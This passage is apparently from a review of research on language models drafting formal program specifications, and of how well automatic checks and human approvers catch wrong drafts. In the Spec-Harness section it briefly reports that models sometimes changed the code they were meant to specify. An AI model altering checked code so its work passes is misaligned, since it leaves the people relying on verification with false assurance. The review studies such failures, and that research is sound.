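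The tests removed many of the weak drafts. Dafny ignores a method's body when it checks code that calls the method, so a test would fail if the postcondition was too weak to guarantee the expected result, even if the method's code was right.

In the four remaining cases, the draft matched the code more closely than the description. One description allows any position at which a value occurs in a list, but the draft required the first. Verification succeeded because the code returns the first position. The other three drafts left out part of the precondition. For example, one description requires a non-empty list, but the draft also allowed empty lists, which the code handles safely. When Faria and colleagues added statements that should be impossible to prove from a faithful specification, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four drafts.

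The gap between 25% and 96% is therefore due more to the working conditions than to the models. Faria and colleagues started from correct programs, supplied tests and allowed repeated attempts. In the C study, the programs were wrong, the models had one attempt, and unclear results counted against them. Someone approving a draft can judge which study is closer to their own situation by checking whether the model saw the code, whether anyone knows the code is correct, and who wrote the tests.

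### People writing and reading formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how often people make mistakes with linear temporal logic, the language that nl2spec produces. The participants were students who had studied the logic in a university course and researchers, most of them in formal methods, who had all encountered it before. They translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

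| Participants | Errors when putting a formula into English | Errors when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always" (`G`). For example, "whenever x holds, y holds from then on" is `G(x -> G(y))`. The formula `G(x -> y)` is too weak because it requires y only at the steps where x holds, so a system in which y stops holding afterwards would pass.

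These percentages probably exaggerate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many misunderstandings in an earlier round. They also asked the students to check only the syntax of their formulas, although the students were used to a tool that also checks meaning. In the larger student group, 18 of the 285 formulas the students wrote fitted a reasonable but unintended reading of the question. Even without these, about 40% would have been wrong.

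In all three groups, people made far fewer mistakes in reading than in writing. This favours approval, which requires reading a formula but not writing one. The evidence is indirect, though. The reading and writing questions were different, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty. Participants also had to explain a formula in their own words, while an approver decides whether a formula matches a request. The approver therefore knows the intended meaning, which may make an error easier to notice or may lead the approver to read that meaning into the formula.

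When explaining formulas, about half of the 57 students forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen. Only two of the formulas they wrote showed the same misunderstanding, though they misused "until" in other ways. An author can avoid an operator they are unsure of, but an approver has to understand whichever operators the model chose, such as the "until" in nl2spec's formula about the two grants.

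### Experts and models on the same problems

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts and models write specifications for the same 164 short Python exercises, from a collection called HumanEval. The experts, researchers with several years of experience in formal proof, wrote their specifications and reviewed one another's, which took several person-weeks. Six models then drafted theirs, given both the description and the correct code for each exercise. All the specifications were in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant, or program that checks proofs step by step.

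Proving that a specification is right for every input is very hard, so Yang and colleagues devised a method called COINS that checks it on particular inputs and outputs. One exercise asks for a list in which the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in order and all the others stay where they were. For the input [9, 1, 3, 2], the right output is [2, 1, 3, 9]. COINS takes a specification through four steps:

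1. Rocq checks that the specification is well formed.
2. A model tries to prove that the specification accepts the right output for one test, such as [2, 1, 3, 9] in this example. It gets up to three attempts, and Rocq checks the proof.
3. The model tries to do the same for every other test. There are about 756 tests per exercise.
4. The model looks at ten wrong outputs, which come from faulty versions of the program. One might be the unsorted list [9, 1, 3, 2]. If the model can prove that the specification accepts any of them, the specification is too weak and fails.

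Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs in the main comparison because it had proved more than the other models in a trial using the experts' specifications.

Of the 164 expert specifications, 50 passed all the steps. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best among the models, with 46 passes, followed by GPT-5 with 25 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 24. At least one of the six models had a passing draft for 59 exercises. That count gives the models up to six chances per exercise and the experts one, so 46 is the fairer number to compare with the experts' 50.

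None of these totals is an error rate, because COINS cannot distinguish a wrong specification from a proof that the model failed to find. For 124 of the expert specifications, the model proved the first test, but for 74 of these it failed on at least one later test. Some of the 74 may be wrong, but the number of proofs required could explain many of the failures. A prover that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 would complete 756 independent proofs less than half the time. The proofs are not fully independent, since the model uses its first proof as a pattern for the rest, but a single failure still stops a specification from passing.

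How experts wrote the specifications also affected the result. Yang and colleagues prepared a second version of the expert specifications without one kind of recursive function, and it did noticeably worse because the proofs were harder.

COINS gives little information about completeness. A specification fails step 4, the test against wrong outputs, only if the model identifies a possible problem and then proves it, so a weak specification can pass. Every specification that passed step 3 also passed step 4, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that specifications that accept all the right outputs are usually precise as well.

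Invalid Rocq code also lowered the models' totals. Of Gemini's 164 drafts, 36 were not well formed, but a drafting tool could send such errors back to the model before a person saw the draft. Of the 128 well-formed drafts, 36% passed, compared with 30% of the expert specifications. The well-formed drafts may have been for easier exercises, so Gemini was not necessarily better than the experts.

Experts and models often succeeded on different exercises. Both had a passing specification for 29 exercises, only the experts for 21, only the models for 30, and neither for 84. Yang and colleagues conclude that experts and models have complementary strengths, but some of the difference may instead come from which proofs the model found. For the 29 shared exercises, the model proved that nine pairs of specifications were equivalent. It proved one direction of the equivalence for three more pairs,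 and the researchers found on inspection that these were equivalent too. It is not known whether the other 17 pairs are equivalent.

On short exercises like these, the best model's drafts passed about as often as specifications that experts had written and reviewed, but it is still unknown how often either set was wrong.

### People writing with a model's help

Two small studies looked at students who wrote specifications with a model's help, and their results point in opposite directions.

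Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, studied 16 undergraduates learning the B-Method, in which a specification describes the possible states of a system and the operations that change them. Each student wrote one specification without AI and later a second one, of similar difficulty, with ChatGPT. Two instructors marked the work. The average mark fell from 78% without AI to 60% with ChatGPT in the 2023 group of six students, and from 73% to 71% in the 2024 group of ten.

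Students who attributed little of their work to ChatGPT tended to get better marks, and a comparison of the texts confirmed that they had reused less of its output. Distrust may have led them to check more carefully, or they may have been stronger students who needed less help, but the study does not show which.

The lower marks are weak evidence that ChatGPT did harm. No control group did both tasks without ChatGPT, so the second task may just have been harder. The first task also counted for 30% of the course mark, while students got no reward for taking part in the study. Capozucca and colleagues also asked the students to put correctness first but otherwise reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 in the first year and GPT-4 in the second, and both are far behind current models.

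Faria and colleagues found a large gain from using a tool that drafts specifications and the hints a proof needs. They studied seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny, each of whom did three tasks by hand and three with the tool. One group used the tool for the tasks that the other group did by hand, so that differences in skill or difficulty would not favour either method. The students succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks with the tool, compared with 42.1% by hand, and took 6.2 minutes on average instead of 11.1.

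Of the 42 tasks, 21 were done with the tool, and 85.7% corresponds to 18 of them. The 42.1% for manual work doesn't correspond to any whole number of the other 21 tasks, but it does correspond to 8 out of 19, so that figure may leave out two tasks. This would not change the overall result, but it matters in so small a study.

Unlike most approvers, the students also had tests for every task that would pass only if the specification was right, so neither they nor the tool had to judge faithfulness unaided. They could keep revising until the tests passed. In ordinary work, somebody would first have to decide what the right results are and write those tests, which is part of an author's job. Success also required loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats, and other help for the verifier. The gain may come as much from these as from better preconditions and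 postconditions.

### Why high ratings do not show that drafts are faithful

Some studies report people's ratings of drafts instead of establishing whether the drafts are correct. The evaluations of SpecGen, which drafts specifications for Java programs, and SpecSyn, which does so for C programs, include such ratings. So does an experiment in which models turned food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a structured form of ordinary language for describing what software should do.

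One wrong symbol can make a specification unfaithful, as in the common-elements draft that reviewers graded "strong". A rating reflects people's impression of the whole text, so a high rating can show that they find a draft clear, relevant or useful without showing that it is faithful.

Raters can lower a score for an error only if they notice it, so high average ratings could mean either that the drafts were good or that the raters missed the mistakes. For example, in the B-Method study's 2023 group, which had only six students, most of those who passed the specification task rated ChatGPT's help with writing well-formed expressions as poor, while those who failed rated it as good.

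Ratings would be more informative if the raters also saw drafts that the researchers knew to be wrong, and gave them clearly lower scores. One experiment directly tested how well 86 programmers could judge whether specifications were right or wrong.

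## Machine checks to run before a person reads the draft

Automatic checks can remove many wrong drafts before a person reads them. They differ mainly in what a person must supply. Tests need inputs with known correct outputs, and a proof of equivalence needs a second specification. Back-translation and comparison across two formal languages need only the request. All of these checks compare the draft with a stand-in for the requester's intent, so a draft can pass every one and still not match that intent.

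### Tests with altered outputs

Testing a specification doesn't require a program. A test consists of an input and an output, and the question is whether the specification accepts the pair. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose an input with a known right output. For the common-elements request, the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3].
2. Check that the draft accepts the right output. If it doesn't, either the draft is unsound or the test is wrong. In one set of tests, Lahiri found one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.
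3. Alter the output in several ways and count how many of the wrong outputs the draft rejects. The share it rejects is its completeness score.

| Output | Weak draft (`==>`) | Corrected draft (`<==>`) |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (right) | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness score | 2/4 | 4/4 |

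The two wrong outputs that the weak draft accepts also point to its fault, because both omit a common element.

The score depends on which wrong outputs the test includes. With only [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], the weak draft would score 2/2. Lahiri's tool makes up to five random changes per test, such as adding a small number to an integer or dropping an element from a list. These changes gave GPT-4's common-elements draft a score of only 0.6, although the reviewers graded it "strong". Random changes can miss subtler faults, though, and Lahiri later argued that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make. In *SpecRL*, a model generates the wrong outputs, targeting boundary cases and off-by-one results.

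Requests with more than one right answer cause two problems. The common-elements request leaves the order open, so [2, 3] and [3, 2] are both right. First, if a tool treats [3, 2] as a wrong output, the faithful draft loses a point for accepting it. Second, the too-strong draft, which requires increasing order, gets a perfect score because it accepts [2, 3] and rejects all four altered outputs. Only a test that lists [3, 2] as a right output would expose the error, and a person would have to notice that the order is open before writing that test.

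The same difficulty affects a method in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), which searches for a second output that the specification accepts for the same input. This method would raise a false alarm for the faithful common-elements draft, but it is effective for tasks with a single right answer. Together with simple tests of preconditions and right outputs, it found faults in 18 of the 161 reference specifications in CLEVER and 13 of the 189 in VERINA, two benchmarks for the proof assistant Lean. Both searches together took less than a day on a laptop.

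Many specifications cannot run as ordinary code, because a phrase such as `forall x` covers infinitely many values. Lahiri's tool therefore checks them with the Dafny verifier. It replaces the method's body with lines that fix the input and set the result to the output under test. If Dafny can verify this small program, the specification accepts the output. Dafny may fail only because it missed a proof, but Lahiri still counts the failure as a rejection because Dafny has already proved the right output by nearly the same reasoning. The 2024 prototype could handle only 64 of 153 specifications, partly because the verifier struggled with recursive definitions and with some statements that a value with a given property exists.

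*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) counts a rejection only when the verifier proves it. It also scores the precondition and postcondition separately, which shows what to repair. In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's draft specification passed verification even though its precondition was too strict and its postcondition too weak. The precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program could turn "a" into "Q".

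Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 Java specifications that had passed verification, nearly all of them from language models. Only 35.6% accepted most correct outputs and rejected most incorrect ones, and 22.7% had no postcondition. The share without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompt, at about a third for two families of prompts and 2.6% for another. In 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe, which a tool can detect by comparing the code before and after. The models worked from code with its descriptive names removed and were given no request, so specifications drafted from a clear request may do better.

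Good tests also need inputs that expose mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where people submit "hacks", which are inputs meant to break another person's solution. These hacks exposed faulty specifications that had passed the site's official tests. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

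### Blind back-translation

Somebody has to work out the right outputs for tests, so it would be convenient if a model could just compare the draft with the request. Amster and colleagues suggest why this goes wrong: a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two models:

1. The first model receives the formal text and writes a plain-English account of what it guarantees. It never sees the request.
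2. The second model, the judge, receives the request and the back-translation but not the formal text. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any difference.

For example, one request is to remove the front element of an array. The specification has this postcondition:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The specification has the right shape, but the slice keeps the first element and drops the last. The first model described the result as all elements except the last, and the judge then identified the mismatch.

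Back-translation can also catch faults that tests miss. An accurate back-translation of the too-strong common-elements draft would include a requirement for increasing order, which is not in the request. The weak draft may be harder to catch this way, because its back-translation would read that the result contains only common elements, and "only" is as easy to misread here as in the sentence about admin tokens.

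Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. The 362 Dafny pairs come from textbook programs, and the rest are competition mathematics problems in the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Researchers usually make the wrong examples for such a test by adding errors to correct ones, but then a judge can score well just by noticing edits. To prevent this, the benchmark includes 1,029 rewrites that a judge should call "faithful" because they keep the original meaning, such as one that joins two `ensures` lines with "and".

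Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful texts that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful texts that it flags. In both single-call methods, one model receives the request and the formal text together. In the informed version, the model also receives a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, as claimcheck's judge does.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
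|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck beats the plain call by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the informed call by 4.2 to 6.0. Showing its judge the formal text as well costs 1.4 to 4.5 points. The first model also needs to stay blind. When it saw the request, the share of unfaithful texts that the judge flagged fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

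Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. On Dafny it also flagged slightly more of the unfaithful specifications than the informed single call did (94.5% compared with 92.3%). But on Lean it flagged only 88.4%, compared with 95.9%, so it let through almost three times as many wrong statements. The informed single call would therefore be better for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong Lean statement, although it raises more false alarms.

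At the Dafny rates, if 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, claimcheck would flag about 19 of them and about seven of the 80 faithful drafts. The approver would receive the other 74 drafts, of which about one would be wrong.

Results may be worse on real drafts, because the benchmark's errors are artificial, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of them negate the whole statement. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand. In that study, back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65 and direct comparison had 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Mathesis used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model.

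The extra step may be unnecessary with a stronger judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the informed single call scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and claimcheck scored within a point of it in every language. Amster and colleagues ran this comparison only with the weaker version of claimcheck, which shows the judge the formal text, so it is unknown whether the fully blind version would help a strong judge.

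*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a solver in place of the judge. A model translates the formal text into English and then back into a second formal text, and the solver checks whether the two formal texts are equivalent. This can reveal an unstable translation, but a wrong draft passes if both translations are accurate. For example, accurately translating the weak common-elements draft into English and back would produce the same weak formula. The method is therefore most useful as a test of consistency, though the paper also discusses adding a check on the English text.

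### Agreement between two formal languages

Another approach is to have a model draft the specification many times and look for agreement. A simple vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Dai and colleagues saw this in 30 drafts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash for the task of finding the last drop in a list. Only five drafts were right. Eight shared the error of always allowing −1, the answer for a list without a drop, and this version won the vote because it was the most common.

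Dai and colleagues try to break up such shared errors by making the model express the specification in two differently structured languages:

1. The model writes drafts in a standard logical notation until ten of them are valid.
2. An algorithm cuts these drafts into fragments, which become the building blocks of two new languages. Both languages can express every draft, but with a different structure. For "if p then q", one might have a single block for "if p then", while the other has separate blocks for "if ... then" and p.
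3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver looks for pairs, one from each language, that mean the same thing. The procedure discards every specification without a partner.

In the example, correct specifications in the two languages matched, and the shared error did not recur in both. The table shows how often accepted specifications were right on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. A specification counted as right if it accepted the outputs of a correct program and rejected those of every faulty program in the test, with some allowance for checks that timed out.

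| Model | HumanEval+, vote | HumanEval+, two languages | LiveCodeBench, vote | LiveCodeBench, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42% | 52% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning off | 63% | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning on | 70% | 81% | 61% | 69% |

Even in the best case, about one in five accepted specifications was wrong. The method also left most tasks unresolved, accepting a specification for only 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Accepting none was often right, because the first drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 73.3% of the HumanEval+ tasks, and the round trip through English for 64.6%, so both must have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks.

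Changing the language reduced shared errors only modestly. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share that were wrong in exactly the same way fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The specifications in both languages come from the same first drafts, so a misreading that dominates those drafts can remain in both.

Disagreement between specifications can be useful when it reveals an ambiguous request. One HumanEval task asks whether a second word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside a first word. The description doesn't cover an empty second word. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty second word, while in the other all ten required "true". The requester could quickly say which answer was intended, whereas a vote among more specifications could not settle it.

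Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, turn such disagreements into precise questions. They order the drafts by logical strength instead of counting them. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", one draft might demand both a certificate and a signed token, another only a certificate, and a third any valid credential. The method starts from the strongest suitable draft and moves to a weaker one only if a model judges that the extra cases it allows still satisfy the rule. A similar search from the other end finds the strongest draft that the rule implies. A formula describes exactly the cases between the two results, which the drafts leave undecided. A request with only an API key might be one of these cases.

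Experts assessed 20 security examples. In five, the draft chosen by majority vote was unsafe to enforce, meaning it could permit something the rule forbids. The ordered search chose no unsafe drafts in these examples. It can still err because a model judges each step, and a check of 152 further rules found that it had made at least three unsafe choices.

### Proof against a reference

If there is a reference specification for the same task, a proof assistant can establish whether the draft is equivalent to it for every input, which no set of tests can do. The CLEVER benchmark accepts a model's draft only with a proof that it is equivalent to a specification written by a person. The result is only as reliable as the reference, however. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER's 161 references and found arguable errors in 80 of them.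 The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

The audit also provides rare evidence about errors in human-written specifications. Half is a high rate, even though some of the faults may matter little in practice. The references tended to be too weak, for example by leaving open what should happen for invalid inputs. The automatic tests flagged only 18 of these references and missed most of the errors.

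A good draft can fail an equivalence check because the reference specification is faulty. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, by the agents' own assessment, but could prove equivalence to the reference for only 67. For 13 problems, neither the draft nor the reference was wrong, because the problem description allowed more than one reading. An equivalence proof can also succeed when both specifications are useless, since any two specifications that accept no output are equivalent.

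Most requests have no reference specification, and anyone who wrote one would already have done the author's work. In *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models write two postconditions for each specification, and these are compared with each other. One states what makes an output correct, and the other is a small program that checks an output and returns yes or no. A theorem in Lean states that the two agree for every valid input. Once Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem, tests of the program also apply to the first postcondition.

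Kimi-K3 wrote and repaired the specifications for 3,037 problems from the programming site LeetCode. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results. Attempts to prove the theorems exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed the tests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgement. Wang and colleagues then made a benchmark of 300 of these problems, with references written by models. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared every part of each problem with its original description.

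The review found errors in 21 of the 300 problems, and a later attempt to prove a program correct revealed one more. Of these 22 problems, ten had an error in the program. Wang and colleagues separately trace how they found 14 specification errors in the benchmark:

| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human review only, after Lean had accepted a proof about the wrong statement | 9 |
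| Both human review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt only, after the draft had passed human review | 2 |

The nine errors survived the proof because both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding. The theorem was true, but it was about the wrong problem.

Proof attempts also caught something that the reviewer had missed. One postcondition had this form:

```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
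```

Lean groups the postcondition `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B` as `∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B`, so it rejected every output. A reader would naturally take it to mean that, for every i below n, A holds exactly when B holds.

Repairs need the same scrutiny as first drafts. In two problems, the judging model flagged a real fault in a draft, but the repair introduced the error that the reviewer later found.

### Errors that still reach the person

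The nine errors that only human review found amount to 3% of the 300 problems. This is a rough estimate of the share of problems that still contain errors after tests, a model's judgement and a proof that two versions agree. The true share may be higher, because a single reviewer checked the problems and missed at least two errors. LeetCode problems also come with explicit input limits and examples, which ordinary requests often lack.

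Wang and colleagues also checked drafts from two models they had trained to write specifications. Two reviewers examined 100 drafts that had passed the automatic tests and the judging models, without seeing those results. They confirmed 90. The other ten were all missing input conditions, such as a limit on the range of values or a required time format. Random tests rarely hit inputs just beyond a missing limit, and the judging models had little guidance on checking preconditions. *Verus-SpecGym* also lists missing input assumptions among the common failures, and three of the four unfaithful drafts in Faria and colleagues' study had the same fault.

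A missing input condition is usually less dangerous than a weak postcondition. It makes the specification cover inputs the requester excluded, so correct code may fail verification, but it does not allow a wrong output for a valid input. An approver can check for missing conditions by comparing the `requires` lines with each limit in the request.

A misreading is harder to find when the draft and its checks share it. If a model misunderstands the request and also supplies the expected outputs, the draft will pass the tests despite the mistake. If the model writes the reference too, the proof may also succeed. Taking expected outputs from existing code is no safer, because any bugs in the code become expected behaviour. Someone who knows what the requester wants should therefore work out at least some of the expected outputs before seeing the draft.

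## How well people notice that a specification is wrong

After a draft passes the automatic checks, someone still has to compare it with the request and notice any remaining errors. Few experiments have measured how well people do this. In the largest, programmers accepted half of the wrong specifications they saw and were as confident about them as about the correct ones. Two experiments with a temporal logic also found that people's confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. All three experiments measured how much approvers miss, but none had people write specifications for the same tasks, so they don't show whether authors would do better.

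### Programmers judging postconditions

Kaufman and Murali surveyed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each of the ten items showed a short function, its description and a postcondition, and most also had a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants judged whether the postcondition correctly described what the function does, assuming the code was right. They also rated how fully it described the behaviour, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

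The 26 functions came from HumanEval, and each had one correct and one incorrect postcondition. "Correct" means sound, so an incorrect postcondition rejects at least one right result. The postconditions came from drafts that Endres and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the faults were real model mistakes.

| | Participants called it correct | Participants called it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
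| Correct postconditions | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect postconditions | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Participants missed 51% of the incorrect postconditions but rejected only about a quarter of the correct ones. Random guessing would have rejected about half of each, so participants could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written (automation bias), or that finding a fault may take more mental effort than confirming that there is none.

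Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. A team therefore could not use its approvers' confidence to choose which approvals to recheck.

Participants who recognised an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). The extra time may have helped those who recognised the fault to find it, or they may have found it early and then worked through an example to be sure. Making approvers read for longer would help only in the first case.

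Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python, experience writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. But they recruited programmers in general, so their results provide little evidence about specialists in formal specification.

### Faults that are easy or hard to see

Results differed greatly between functions, which the averages don't show. For a follow-up study, Kaufman and Murali chose the three functions with the largest gap between the two accuracy figures and the two with the smallest.

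| Function | Recognised the correct postcondition | Recognised the incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |

`common` is the sorted version of the common-elements task. Its incorrect postcondition compares the result with a list that can contain duplicates, and 90% of readers accepted it. However, the survey produced only 719 usable judgements of 52 postconditions, or about 14 each, so the other 10% were probably one or two people.

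The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and Murali discuss a model's postcondition for it, which requires the list to contain two unequal numbers closer than the threshold if the answer is "true". For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the right answer is "true" because the entries are 0 apart, but the postcondition rejects it because they are equal. The model had written `i != j` to avoid comparing an entry with itself, but in this formula `i` and `j` stand for values, not positions. The postcondition is also too weak, since it requires nothing when the answer is "false", so a function that always returns "false" would pass.

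Most readers rejected the correct postcondition for `match_parens` and recognised that the incorrect one was wrong. A tendency to say yes cannot explain this, so something about how each formula looks must also matter.

To find out how people reach their judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more participants to think aloud while judging one postcondition for each of the five functions. They identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

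- Clause comparison: match each part of the postcondition with a part of the function or its description.
- Logic walk-through: follow the data through the postcondition step by step.
- Positive example: find an input and output of the function that the postcondition accepts.
- Negative example: find an input and output of the function that the postcondition rejects.
- Intuition: decide that the postcondition seems right or wrong without checking it systematically.

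Think-aloud participants commonly used clause comparison on the postconditions that survey participants had judged well. Survey accuracy was at least 75% for five of the ten postconditions, and for four of these, every think-aloud participant who saw the postcondition used clause comparison. For example, the incorrect postcondition for `any_int` omits the requirement that all the inputs be integers, and a reader who checks the requirements one by one will notice the omission.

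The same strategy probably misleads readers of the faulty `common` postcondition. Each requirement seems to match some part of it, but the fault lies in how the parts combine. The pairs that nl2spec shows its users encourage the same kind of comparison.

Participants used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases when they judged a postcondition incorrect. In 14 of those, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. They seldom looked for a counterexample to a postcondition that seemed right, although doing so could have revealed the errors they missed.

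Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a formula is hard, so intuition may not have caused the mistakes.

The think-aloud participants judged 39 of 50 postconditions correctly (78%), although 30 of the 50 were wrong. On the same mix of items, the survey participants would have been right about 56% of the time. Explaining each judgement to a researcher may make people more careful, but ten people are too few to establish this, and all ten also had accurate comments to read.

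The odds of a right answer were about twice as high for postconditions that contained a type check or an arithmetic equality. They were about a third lower for postconditions that contained an implication ("if ... then") or stated a property of each element, though these two decreases were at the edge of statistical significance. The weak common-elements draft contains an implication (`==>`) and states a property of each element.

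### Explanations in plain language

Kaufman and Murali originally designed their experiment to test whether comments help. Before collecting data, they preregistered a prediction that a comment would improve accuracy, depending on its quality. Each postcondition appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment. An exact comment matched the postcondition, an over-specified one added a requirement, an under-specified one left a requirement out, and an incorrect one did both. For the correct `common` postcondition, the under-specified comment mentioned both lists and the sorting but not that each element must occur only once.

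Comments did not improve accuracy. Participants spent longer on items with an exact comment than on items without a comment (about 115 seconds compared with 94), but they were not significantly more accurate.

Under-specified comments may have made participants less accurate. Those who read one were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had no comment, and they were more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99). Their accuracy was significantly lower only when compared with that of participants who read exact comments, and that evidence is modest (p = 0.037, in a study that tested several comparisons without correcting for their number). The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger (p = 0.005).

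A back-translation that leaves out a condition resembles an under-specified comment, so an approver who reads it beside the formula may become more confident without understanding more. Newer models probably make fewer such omissions than GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the comments. But fewer omissions would only make back-translations more like the exact comments, and readers given those did no better than readers given no comments.

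Other researchers have tested explanations of linear temporal logic in the classroom. For *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students learn the logic and then interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. The researchers used their findings to improve the prompt and then assessed the new descriptions. A later project by the same group, *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026), examines how students use a model's explanations while translating formulas into English. These tasks test whether a student understands a formula, but an approver also has to notice where the formula differs from the request. The result for exact comments suggests that an accurate explanation may not be enough for that.

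### What the programmers did not have to do

The 51% miss rate covers only unsound postconditions. Participants rated how complete each postcondition was, but they did not have to reject weak ones. For the sound postconditions, Kaufman and Murali compared these ratings with the share of faulty programs that each postcondition catches. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18 (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). An approver who judges completeness this poorly would often fail to tell a weak draft from a strong one.

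For example, an empty list always satisfies the correct postcondition for `common`. The 92% of readers who accepted it got credit for a right answer, but they would all have been wrong if the question had been whether the postcondition was faithful. Some readers may also have called a sound postcondition incorrect because it left something out. That would have been a good reason, but the scoring counted the answer as a mistake.

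Participants judged each postcondition against code and a description they were given, rather than against their own intent. This may have made the task easier, because they could trace the code to find the right output for any input, but they also had to understand a function somebody else had written, which may have made it harder. A requester who approves a draft before any code exists has no code to trace or understand, so their miss rate could be higher or lower than the participants'.

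No one wrote a postcondition for comparison. Greenman and colleagues' error rates for writing temporal logic can't serve as that comparison because they come from a different language and different questions. A fair test would give authors and approvers the same requests and check all the resulting specifications in the same way.

### Robot plans and temporal logic

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested whether people notice when a specification for a robot allows too much, which the programmers' experiment did not test. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the operators of linear temporal logic. For example, `F[0,30]` means "at some point between steps 0 and 30", and `G[0,30]` means "at every step from 0 to 30".

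Robotics researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found none that had tested it on people other than their own authors. It then reports a test with 62 people, mostly from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

Participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. They judged whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether that was because no plan could meet it or because some plans that met it would lose. For example, a specification might require only that a blue player reach the flag and return within 30 steps. It is invalid because it allows a route that runs into a red player, even though many of the plans it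 allows would win. In this report, a specification that allows losing plans is incomplete.

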